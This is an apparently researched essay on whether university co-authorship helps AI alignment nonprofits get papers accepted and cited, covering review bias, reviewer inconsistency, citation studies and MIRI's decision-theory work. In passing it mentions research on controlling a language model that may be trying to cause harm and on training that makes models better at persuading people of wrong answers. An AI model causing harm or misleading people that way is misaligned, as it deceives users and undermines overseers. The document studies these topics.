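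This evidence of institutional bias looks less strong than Tran and colleagues say it is. In a model that includes the last author's reputation, the effect of a top-ten university has a p-value of 0.072, which they call significant although it misses the usual 0.05 threshold. By that model, a paper that otherwise had a 50% chance of acceptance would have about a 57% chance if it came from a top-ten university. The same approach shows no advantage for Google's papers and a penalty of half a point for Microsoft's, which is hard to explain as a preference for famous names. The study also can't show how a nonprofit's paper would have done without a university co-author, because it compares highly ranked universities with everyone else and 85% of the papers had at least one academic author.

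A preprint can undo much of the anonymity. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers for ICML 2021 and for a conference on economics and computation. More than a third of respondents said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Others had already come across the work. At ICML, about 11% of the reviewers asked were familiar with preprints from the ten top-ranked institutions, compared with 7% for other preprints.

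Papers with preprints get accepted more often. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that ICLR accepted 30% of the 2020 submissions that were online before the decision and 17% of the rest. Authors may be quicker to post their best work, so part of this gap may be a selection effect, like the one that arises when comparing joint papers with others.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove that effect in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, using ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022. They used citations to check for differences in quality. Better papers should get both better reviews and more citations, so if papers posted early are also cited more, some of their apparent advantage in review probably comes from quality. This method works only to the extent that early posting doesn't itself increase citations. After the correction,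 they found at most a small effect of early posting on acceptance, with no significant difference between high-ranked and low-ranked institutions.

That conflicts with Tran and colleagues, who found that a visible preprint added 0.67 points for papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell as a group and almost nothing for papers from universities outside the top ten. Elazar and his co-authors used more recent years and tried harder to account for quality, so their result deserves more weight. Neither study looked at alignment research separately, though. Alignment is a small field where people often discuss work on public forums before submitting it, so a specialist reviewer may recognize a Redwood or FAR.AI project without searching. The reviewer would then know which nonprofit was involved as well as which professor, and these experiments did not test whether a nonprofit's name helps or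 hurts.

### How much of a decision is chance

The same paper, with the same authors, can get different decisions from different reviewers. In 2014, the chairs of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

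They also estimated how much of each score reflected the paper itself. Their model divides the score $y_{i,j}$ that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{i,j}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the judgment that all reviewers of the paper share, $b_j$ is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. After they corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the variation in the corrected scores came from reviewers' personal opinions.

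*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. The 882 papers include 118 that were withdrawn after the first reviews and counted as agreements. Without these, the committees disagreed on 27%. On 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee were unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

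A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that was rejected or withdrawn. These figures put a rough limit on how much a co-author can help by improving a paper. Turning a typical rejected paper into a typical accepted one would raise its chance of acceptance by about 34 percentage points. University co-authors would have to improve about 29 of every 100 papers by that much to raise the overall acceptance rate by 10 points.

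ICLR seems to be similar. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026), an independent researcher, used public scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two ICLR committees would disagree 20–25% of the time. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it overstated how consistent decisions were with four reviewers per paper, so the true figure may be higher.

Chance makes it hard to learn anything from a few decisions, but it does not by itself favor either group of papers. A bias could even make decisions more consistent, because both committees would agree more often if they both preferred papers from MIT. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that chose papers by the number of references would also be consistent without being correct.

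A nonprofit researcher's belief that a professor's co-authorship got a paper accepted is weak evidence that it did, because authors often misjudge their papers' chances. In a survey at the same conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that authors typically gave their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, while the conference accepted about 26%. Co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

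### Two papers on one decision theory

The closest thing to a matched pair is two philosophy papers that present the same new theory of rational choice. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, which a philosophy journal rejected. Soares also wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020.

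Functional decision theory concerns cases in which someone has predicted what a person will do. Suppose a demon shows you two transparent boxes, one with $1,000 and the other with $1 million. The demon, who is usually right, put in the million only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. According to causal decision theory, a standard view, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Under functional decision theory, you consider what would follow if your way of making decisions recommended one option or the other. If it recommended taking both, the demon would probably have foreseen this and left out the million. On this theory, you should therefore take only the million, even though you can see the $1,000 as well.

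The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the rejected paper and later published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He wrote that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought the rejected paper met only the first of these standards.

His main complaint about clarity was that Yudkowsky and Soares switched between two versions of the theory. In some passages the agent asks what would happen if she took only one box, and in others she asks what would happen if functional decision theory recommended doing so. The answers can differ. If the second box is empty, someone who takes only that box gets nothing, whatever the theory recommends.

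Schwarz objected that the paper did not mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. He also thought its criticism of rival theories was mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken, and that the paper ignored most of the detailed versions of causal decision theory.

His more serious objections were to the arguments. The theory requires an agent to imagine that a mathematical procedure gives a result it doesn't actually give, like imagining that 2 + 2 is 5. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement like this. Without some other rule for what follows, the theory can't determine what would be in the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged this as an open problem, but Schwarz wanted them to say more about it. He also disputed their claim that agents who follow the theory do better, arguing that an agent who already faces a blackmailer is better off paying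 a small sum than refusing and being ruined.

An academic co-author who specialized in the field would probably have known Fisher's and Gauthier's work and noticed where the paper misdescribed its rivals. They might not have been able to solve the problem of mathematical falsehoods, because that is a problem with the theory itself.

Schwarz says the rejection had nothing to do with the authors being outsiders or with his disagreeing with them. He had recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been revised once. He found their decision understandable and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. His account is unusually detailed, but it describes his own motives and does not cover what the editors or any other referees thought.

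The different outcomes prove little about Levinstein's effect. The two manuscripts differ in their arguments and examples, and different referees presumably read them. Schwarz does not name the journal, so the papers may have gone to different journals. Levinstein's presence is also not the only difference between the author teams, because the other paper has Yudkowsky. Levinstein may also have chosen to work on the version of the idea that he thought philosophers would accept. If each paper had the same 5% chance of acceptance and exactly one was accepted, there would still be a 50% probability that it was the one with the academic.

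Recognizing an author could also have affected the outcome. Both papers were online from 2017, and Schwarz knew Yudkowsky as a prominent blogger whose writing on decision theory he had always struggled with. *Goal Misgeneralization* raises a similar difficulty because its presentation and author list changed at the same time.

### Accepted papers without a university

Nonprofits can get papers into the main conferences without a university co-author. Redwood's *AI Control*, which tests ways to get useful work from a language model that may be trying to cause harm, appeared at ICML in 2024 and was one of the few papers there selected for a talk. All four authors listed Redwood, and none listed a university. METR's papers on its RE-Bench tests of AI research ability and on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete may be further examples, but each has many authors, and just one listing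 a university would make it a joint paper.

*AI Control* shows that a paper can be accepted without a university co-author. A professor might have made no difference to its chances but could still have helped weaker Redwood papers.

A nonprofit's overall acceptance rate would be more informative, but the available records mostly leave out rejections. FAR.AI's publication list includes the papers it has released but not every submission it has made. MATS's surveys count alumni who have published, but those who haven't may never have submitted anything.

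The tracker's count of 48 papers for MATS also leaves out rejections. The acceptance rate would be 40% if those papers came from 120 submissions and 20% if they came from 240.

Resubmissions complicate the count further. Suppose a team submits a paper to three conferences in turn and only the last accepts it. The team's acceptance rate is one in three if each submission counts separately, but 100% if each paper counts once. If every submission has a 25% chance of acceptance, a team that tries up to three times per paper would publish about 58% of its papers, while a team that tries only once would publish 25%. Doctoral students need publications more than most nonprofit staff do, so a university co-author might raise the number of published papers by insisting on another attempt, even if reviewers liked the papers no better.

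### A test with ICLR's public record

A direct test would compare the acceptance rates of joint papers and papers by nonprofits alone, counting every submission. Let $p_1$ be the acceptance rate without a university and $p_2$ the rate with one, and let $\bar p$ be their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

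submissions. For a rise from 25% to 35%, $n$ is about 330. That rise is close to the effect of a top university's name on a reviewer's recommendation in the 2017 experiment, so it would be a large effect for a double-blind conference. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% would take about 1,250 submissions in each group.

ICLR is the obvious source of data, because it makes rejected papers public. NeurIPS kept them private in 2021 unless the authors chose otherwise. Huang counts 11,213 accepted, 17,426 rejected and 7,474 withdrawn papers in ICLR's record from 2017 to 2025. A researcher would have to decide whether to include the withdrawn papers, because ICLR's overall acceptance rate is 39% without them and 31% with them. Authors often withdraw after bad reviews, and a nonprofit that can publish on its own website may withdraw more readily. Leaving out withdrawn papers could then make nonprofits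 working alone look more successful than they were.

Researchers would also need to know where the authors worked when they submitted the paper. Tran and colleagues matched ICLR authors to universities through their profiles on OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews. But people update their profiles when they move, as Lawrence Chan does, so the affiliations listed on the paper, if there are any, would be a better guide.

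The greatest obstacle is probably the small number of papers by nonprofits alone. At acceptance rates of 25% and 35%, 330 submissions in each group would produce about 200 accepted papers, including about 80 with no university co-author. The tracker found only about 600 linked papers at all three conferences, and those include company papers and university work with a philanthropic grant. If ICLR had received 100 submissions from nonprofits alone and 500 joint ones, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. Comparing reviewers' scores would help, because scores provide more information than yes-or-no decisions.

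Even a large sample would show only the gap between the two groups, which includes the selection effect. Adjusting for topic, year, team size and the authors' earlier publications would remove some of that effect. Comparing papers that ICLR rejected with the versions that later appeared elsewhere would remove more. If papers that gained a university co-author between versions did better on their next attempt than papers that kept the same authors, selection would be a less likely explanation, though professors might still pick the rejected papers that were easiest to fix.

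To test more cleanly whether professors improve papers, a funder could invite nonprofits to send in drafts before a conference deadline, choose half of them at random and pay professors to advise those teams. All the teams would then submit their papers to double-blind review as usual. This would separate the value of academic advice from any effect of the professor's name. However, detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 25% to 35% would take about 660 drafts, more than alignment nonprofits are likely to produce for any one deadline.

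## Whether joint papers are cited more

Citation counts can include papers that no conference accepted, if they appeared as preprints. Several large studies compare citation counts for papers from one institution and papers from several. None of them covers alignment nonprofits, but they suggest how much a university co-author might affect citations, and how much of that effect remains after accounting for other differences between papers.

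### Collaboration between universities

*Multi-University Research Teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) studied papers from 1975 to 2005 by researchers at 662 American universities. Its citation analysis compared teams at a single university with teams from exactly two, using papers from 1995 onward and adjusting for subfield, team size and year of publication. In science and engineering, 32.7% of the single-university papers received more citations than average, and two-university papers were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do so. In the social sciences, the single-university rate was 34.1% and the advantage for two-university papers was 5.8 points.

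Elite universities gained most. When both partners were among the top 5% of universities, joint papers had an advantage of 6.2 points in science and engineering and 11.7 in the social sciences over papers from a single university in that group. When both were in the bottom 80%, joint papers had no advantage in the social sciences and a slight disadvantage in science and engineering. Papers that paired a higher-ranked university with a lower-ranked one usually fell between the two universities' own rates, but closer to the higher one.

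If the same pattern held for nonprofits, a little-known organization would gain a good deal from writing with Berkeley but little from writing with an obscure university. The study can't test this because its sample is restricted to universities, so a paper by Redwood and Berkeley would not qualify. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi explain in the supplement, *Multi-university Research Collaborations*, that they chose this restriction because other research institutions are harder to identify and categorize.

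The adjustments also don't account for how good the individual researchers are. A professor who looks beyond her own university can choose from many more partners, and the strongest researchers probably get the most invitations. In science and engineering, top universities worked with one another 14% more often than random pairing would produce. Some of the citation advantage of joint papers may therefore come from how researchers choose their partners.

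### Companies and universities in AI

Papers by companies and universities are a closer parallel, because one partner is outside academia. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, modeled citations to 149,303 papers from AI conferences. They counted each paper's citations over three years and took logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few enormous hits. They then added adjustments one at a time. The authors' seniority includes their h-index: a researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each. Converted back from logarithms, the advantage of mixed teams was roughly as follows:

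| Mixed teams compared with | No adjustment | Team size | Team size and seniority | All adjustments, including field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University-only teams | 63% | 51% | 41% | 39% |
| Company-only teams | 25% | 24% | 16% | 15% |

In Liang and colleagues' model, the advantage shrinks but does not disappear after they control for team size and field. They write in one passage that it "goes away", but later in the paper they say that it "diminished".

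The second row matters more for a nonprofit deciding whether to invite a professor, because it compares a team outside academia with a team that includes academics. The 15% advantage is modest. Nonprofits might gain more than companies, since they start with less money and fame, but the study offers no way to check this.

Other studies disagree about whether a company's papers are cited more when they have university co-authors. *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, by Chow and Poon, two students at the University of Hong Kong, analyzed 399,881 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. After adjustment, a company-only paper had a 19.3% chance of being among the most-cited tenth of its year, compared with 15.4% for a mixed company-university paper and 9.4% for a university-only paper. Yamauchi and Katsurai describe an earlier analysis that also found the greatest impact for papers by company researchers alone.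 However, *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) reports unadjusted averages in which mixed papers received over 50% more citations than company-only ones. At one point in that study's data, though, company-only papers averaged about 300 citations, mixed papers about 200 and university-only papers 21.

The studies agree that university researchers' papers are cited more when a company is involved, but disagree on whether companies' papers gain from university co-authors. Who leads the work may explain part of the disagreement. Liang and colleagues found that joint papers were most likely to be highly cited when both the first and last authors worked in industry, and less likely when academics led them.

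Companies also seem to pick universities that are already successful. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) ranks universities by how much AI research they do with companies and finds that those near the top have more citations per paper. This evidence is slightly circular, because a university's average includes the papers it wrote with companies. Jones and his co-authors avoided that problem by ranking universities only on papers their researchers wrote without outside partners.

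A citation advantage also does not necessarily mean that a paper changed the direction of research. Some analysts try to measure this with a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing its sources. Chow and Poon found that university-only papers were more likely than the others to be in the top tenth on this index, but Liang and colleagues found that company papers scored 42% higher than university papers on average. Because these results are inconsistent, the index is a poor substitute for citations.

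### What alignment publication lists contain

No published work appears to compare citations to joint papers with citations to papers by alignment nonprofits alone. The closest work is Riedel and Deibel's 2020 *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection meant to help donors assess organizations. They totaled each organization's citations across about 360 papers from 2016 to 2020. If two organizations on their list had produced a paper with 60 citations, each received 30.

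Their list mixes nonprofits such as MIRI with companies and university centers such as CHAI, but it leaves out ordinary university departments, so a paper by MIRI and a professor in one would count as MIRI's alone. The database also predates Redwood, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and most of the other nonprofits that now write joint papers.

More recent counts come from MATS, whose page for its summer 2024 fellows lists 35 papers with their authors and citations. The median is 15 citations and the mean is 34.7 (all figures from the page are this reference's own count). The mean drops to 24.3 without the most-cited paper, which has 389 citations and shows that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests.

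The page doesn't list the authors' affiliations, so it can't be used to compare papers with and without university co-authors. Guessing affiliations from names would introduce errors. For example, the page gives OpenAI as the employer of Micah Carroll, a mentor who co-wrote a paper on manipulative chatbots. Anyone relying on that entry would classify the paper as a company paper and overlook its last author, the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan. The page also can't be used to compare papers from the same year, because it dates all 35 to the same week of December 2025, evidently when someone entered them.

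The page does allow two other comparisons:

| Papers by summer 2024 fellows | Number | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more authors | 21 | 24 |
| Four or fewer authors | 14 | 10 |
| At least one mentor whom the page places at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI | 20 | 32.5 |
| No such mentor | 15 | 7 |

Mentors at these companies may choose topics that more people follow, have better access to models or be better known. The gap is much larger than the 15% in the company study, and it could easily hide an effect of university co-authors or be mistaken for one.

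Citation counts also vary widely among papers with well-known professors. An experimental paper co-written by Jacob Steinhardt has 69 citations. It shows that a common training method can make language models better at convincing people of wrong answers. The paper with Dragan has 40. Stuart Russell's paper, a mathematical study of when an AI system would let a person switch it off, has 4. All three are Berkeley professors, so the university's name can't explain the differences, but the papers' subjects might.

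### How the choice of projects can produce the whole gap

Suppose that empirical papers average 100 citations and theory papers 10, whether or not a university researcher is among the authors. Suppose also that 80% of joint papers are empirical, compared with 20% of papers by nonprofits alone. The averages are then

$$0.8\times100+0.2\times10=82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times100+0.8\times10=28$$

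Joint papers average almost three times as many citations as other papers, but only because more of them are empirical. The share of empirical papers is 60 percentage points higher among joint papers, and empirical papers average 90 more citations than theory papers, which accounts for the full gap of 54 citations (0.6 × 90).

Using medians limits the effect of a single paper with 389 citations, but it doesn't correct for a different mix of topics. If every empirical paper had 100 citations and every theory paper had 10, the median would be 100 for joint papers and 10 for the others, a wider gap than the one between the averages.

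The mix of theoretical and empirical papers could also hide a real benefit of co-authorship. Suppose that a university co-author raises any paper's citations by half, but professors mostly join theory projects, so that only 20% of joint papers are empirical, compared with 80% of other papers. Joint papers then average 42 citations and the others 82. Such a skew toward theory is plausible for some organizations, since Oxford's contribution to *Corrigibility* and Melbourne's to the Timaeus study were both theoretical.

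Real papers can differ by more than the invented 100 and 10 citations. MATS's winter 2023 page lists 475 citations for the paper by Turner and others on their steering method. Its winter 2024 page lists 3 for a paper by Ali Cataltepe and Vanessa Kosoy that uses category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to describe computations. The steering paper's cohort was a year earlier, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

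Comparing empirical papers only with empirical papers, and theory papers only with theory papers, would remove the gap in the example. In practice, papers within each category also differ. If professors prefer experiments on language models to experiments in simple games, and the language model experiments attract more citations, comparing all empirical papers would still be misleading.

### Other differences between the papers

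Older papers have had more time to collect citations, but a paper's age isn't always obvious. Riedel and Deibel use the formal publication date when there is one, so, as they point out, *Cheating Death in Damascus* counts as a 2020 paper even though it was online by 2017. Since university researchers have more reason to pursue formal publication, this rule could make joint papers look younger than they are, and so unusually well cited for their age. Counting citations over the first three years after the preprint would fix that.

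Papers need to be compared with others from the same year because the field is growing. The 2026 tracker counts 101 AI safety papers at the three main conferences in 2023 and 744 in 2025, so a recent paper has far more potential citers in its first years than an older one did.

Papers with more authors tend to attract more citations. Northwestern University's annual research report (2007) summarizes findings that teams typically produce more highly cited work than individuals, and that this advantage has grown. In the model by Liang and colleagues, each additional author is associated with about 8% more citations. A paper with more authors has more people to do the work, present it and mention it to colleagues.

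Adjusting for team size, however, changes the question. If a nonprofit team of four adds a professor, the paper has five authors. Comparing it with other five-author papers shows whether the professor adds more citations than another nonprofit researcher would. Comparing it with four-author papers shows whether adding the professor increases citations at all, although any fifth author might have had the same effect.

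Authors also cite their own work. A professor who publishes ten papers over the next two years and cites the joint paper in half of them adds five citations, a third of the median on the summer 2024 page. An analyst can remove these citations by ignoring any later paper that shares an author with the original. Citations from close colleagues are harder to remove. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), papers with industry funding mostly cite other industry-funded papers. Alignment researchers may also mostly cite one another, since they share offices, funders and forums. Counting only citations from outside that group would show whether a university co-author helped a paper reach new readers.

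The same study shows why analysts should record funding and company co-authors. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Funding can pay for larger experiments whoever the authors are, although funders also pick promising projects. Many joint papers have company researchers among their authors, including the debate study by Khan and colleagues. If Anthropic researchers appeared on joint papers more often than on other nonprofit papers, analysts could mistake the effect of Anthropic's contribution for the effect of the university's.

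Researchers normally cite the data and code they use, so releasing either can increase a paper's citations. Among the summer 2024 papers, METR's RE-Bench, which comes with its test environments, has 53 citations. BatchTopK, a method for finding interpretable features inside models, comes with code and has 48. But two other papers that released their tests or code have only 1 and 2. A release probably helps most when many researchers already need the material.

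Finally, citation counts miss much of what nonprofits write. In 2020, Riedel and Deibel found 161 blog posts and similar web items on technical safety, compared with 82 conventional papers. They left the web items out of their analysis because their coverage of them was too patchy. In a more recent example, MATS lists the AI Futures Model, a website from December 2025 that forecasts AI progress, with no citation count. If nonprofits working alone turn only their best posts into papers, while university co-authors insist on a paper every time, the comparison would be between the nonprofits' best solo work and nearly all of the joint work. Joint papers could then look worse than they should.

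### Following the same researchers

A better design would compare papers by the same researcher before and after they gained a university tie. This removes anything about the person that stays the same, such as talent or a clear writing style. In symbols, if $C_{ip}$ is the number of citations that paper $p$ by researcher $i$ receives in its first three years, an analyst could estimate

$$\ln(1+C_{ip})=a_i+t_p+\beta J_p+\gamma X_p+e_{ip}$$

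Here $a_i$ is the researcher's usual level and $t_p$ adjusts for the paper's year. $J_p$ is 1 for a joint paper and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the effect of a university co-author. $X_p$ covers topic, team size, company co-authors and released code, and $e_{ip}$ covers chance and everything unmeasured.

Researchers also improve with time, and universities are more likely to take an interest in those whose careers are going well. The analyst would therefore need to compare researchers who gain a university tie with similar colleagues who never do. Suppose one researcher's papers go from 10 citations each to 25 after she starts working with a professor, while her colleagues' papers go from 10 to 20 over the same period. A before-and-after comparison would attribute a 150% increase to her work with the professor. If her papers would have reached 20 citations anyway, as her colleagues' did,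 the increase is 25%.

Even this comparison would be misleading if she began working with the professor because she had just had an unusually good idea. Ties that start or end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research are more informative. Oxford's closure of the Future of Humanity Institute ended its researchers' affiliations there, regardless of how promising their current projects were. But the institute was small, and its staff lost their colleagues and offices as well as the Oxford name, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the affiliation.

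Some of the data exist. The publication tracker MATS uses, which has 584 entries, records citation counts for individual fellows, but only for work after the program. An analyst would have to add each fellow's earlier papers and the affiliations on every title page. MATS's main research list could help with timing because it seems to give real publication dates.

The sample would have to be large, because citations vary so much from paper to paper. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of papers needed in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is about

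$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the effect and $s$ the standard deviation, both on the logarithmic scale. For the 35 papers by summer 2024 fellows, $s$ is about 1.4. At that spread, detecting a 39% increase in citations would take about 290 papers in each group, and detecting a 15% increase about 1,500. Following the same researchers would reduce the number, because part of the spread comes from differences between people, but 35 papers would still be far too few.

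## Which research agendas universities took up

A paper can be cited hundreds of times without anyone outside its authors' circle continuing the work. Academic legitimacy also requires passing peer review and further work by university researchers with no ties to the authors.

Conference papers on AI safety are spread unevenly across alignment agendas. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 tracker, 657 (28%) are on interpretability, 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities and 27 (about 1%) on agent foundations. Only 9 are on AI control, although ICML chose Redwood's 2024 paper on it for a talk. A language model assigned the subjects, so the boundaries are rough. The tracker also covers only machine learning conferences, while agent foundations researchers often write for logicians or philosophers.

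### Agent foundations

MIRI made technical research its main activity in 2013. In a conversation that October, a MIRI representative said one reason was that technical research brought more "traction with academia" than work on strategy (Open Philanthropy, 2013).

Much of the agenda concerned reasoning under limits. Nobody knows the digit of π at position $10^{100}$, so it seems sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the definition of π determines the digit, so each possibility must have probability 0 or 1. MIRI wanted a theory of probability for reasoners who haven't finished the calculation. It also wanted to know how a system could trust reasoning like its own, for example when checking a new version of itself before installing it.

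University researchers began co-authoring papers early. *Corrigibility*, co-authored by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, appeared in January 2015. Later that year, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, presented a paper at a conference on theorem proving. In 2016, Jan Leike of the Australian National University and two MIRI researchers published a paper at UAI, a peer-reviewed conference on reasoning under uncertainty. UAI is not one of the three main venues, but its review is much stricter than a workshop's.

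### Twelve reviewers in 2016

Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to assess when deciding whether to fund it. MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months. According to Open Philanthropy, technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part in the review. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student.

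The twelve reviewers were eight anonymous outsiders and four advisers, whose names are public but not matched to particular reviews. The foundation reports one external reviewer for the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar and two for each of three others, which accounts for only seven of the eight outsiders. The fifth result had no external review because MIRI had not yet written it up.

Of the three papers reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), Fallenstein and Kumar's got the best reviews. Gödel's theorems prevent a powerful logical system from proving its own consistency, which seems to rule out a program that checks proofs about its successors in the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar built a series of levels inside an existing theorem prover. Each level can trust the one below it, but each added level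 requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large sets. The external reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and estimated that about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that they had not tried the method on actual self-updating software.

The other two papers dealt with probability. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements are consistent with the logical relations between them and converge over time. One external reviewer objected that it would be impossibly slow and that a user who stopped it early could not tell how far the current estimate was from the final one. This reviewer thought that the general area seemed exciting and that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".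 The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm outperformed earlier ones.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* addressed the problem of learning from the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One external reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem and pointed to an existing framework that would have worked. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

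The internal advisers were asked mainly about relevance to safety, and even the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar did less well on that question. One adviser found it about as promising as other safety research. Another called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew but rated it less promising than usual, because they expected future AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* preferred research on systems that people were building, such as work on a method that corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well things will go.

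Open Philanthropy concluded that the MIRI work it reviewed was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though it considered Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers believed a supervised student would have done substantially more. It gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

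The advisers' remark is some of the most direct testimony that MIRI lacked the supervision that universities provide. Listing a university on a paper did not supply it. *Inductive Coherence* counts as a joint paper because it lists the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Southern California, but the two authors with those affiliations, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also list MIRI, and no professor from either university was a co-author. Kumar, by contrast, was a major contributor to the theorem prover that he and Fallenstein used. The contrast suggests that a co-author helps most by knowing the field whose reviewers will judge the work, though the reviewers may simply have liked a better paper.

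In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the criticisms, and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications of the disputed proof. Soares explained that MIRI chose problems that established methods didn't suit, because other researchers were less likely to solve them. He wrote that part of the reason for a nonprofit to do this work was that such problems are "often an awkward fit for academia".

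He had also recorded his expectations beforehand. He gave a 60% chance that external reviewers would be lukewarm about *Inductive Coherence* and a 57% chance that they would be lukewarm about the paper on delays. Those forecasts were reasonable, but he gave only a 10% chance of a good external review for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which was the one that got it. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

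MIRI (2016) argued that the two criticized papers had led directly to a stronger result, logical induction, which is the fifth result that Open Philanthropy saw before it was written up. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements and adjusts them so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The resulting probabilities reflect both logical relations and patterns such as the apparent randomness of π's digits.

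In 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's logical induction result very favorably. On balance, the foundation's advisers remained skeptical. Its grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 totaled about $14 million, though MIRI also spent money on other research.

Few university researchers took up corrigibility, and even those who seem to be outsiders can have ties to independent alignment organizations. Hudson, who worked alone on corrigibility at Toronto in 2025, had earlier co-written *Conditioning Predictive Models* with Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher.

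### Functional decision theory in philosophy

Functional decision theory began within agent foundations, but its proponents wanted philosophers to accept it, so it offers a separate test of whether publication brings acceptance. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field. If publication helped, philosophers should have become more receptive to the theory after May 2020.

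The best-known academic criticism came earlier, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) by the Oxford philosopher MacAskill. He responded mainly to the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that a journal had rejected, though he had also read a revised draft of the paper co-written with Levinstein. He wrote that many people in the online rationalist community took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not.

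His main example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb on the left because she predicted that you would take the right box. She errs once in $10^{24}$ cases. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the left box, even though the bomb will kill you.

The reasoning is easiest to follow from before the prediction. Someone whose policy is to take the right-hand box always loses $100. Someone whose policy is to take the left one meets a bomb only if the predictor errs. If $V$ is how bad the death would be in dollars, the left-hand policy is better when

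$$10^{-24}\,V<100,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad V<10^{26}$$

Defenders accept this result, since anyone who could commit in advance would choose the cheaper policy. MacAskill replies that you can already see the bomb. He argues that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the one that is better for them, and that any plausible theory has to respect that.

MacAskill also doubted that the theory gives definite advice. It applies when the predictor has run something like your own reasoning, but a predictor might rely only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. It can also be unclear whether two machines run the same procedure. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when a familiar one does not. If the sign means "negative" on both, the calculators compute different things. If it means "positive" on the foreign one,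 they compute the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which reading is correct, which leaves the theory's recommendation undetermined too.

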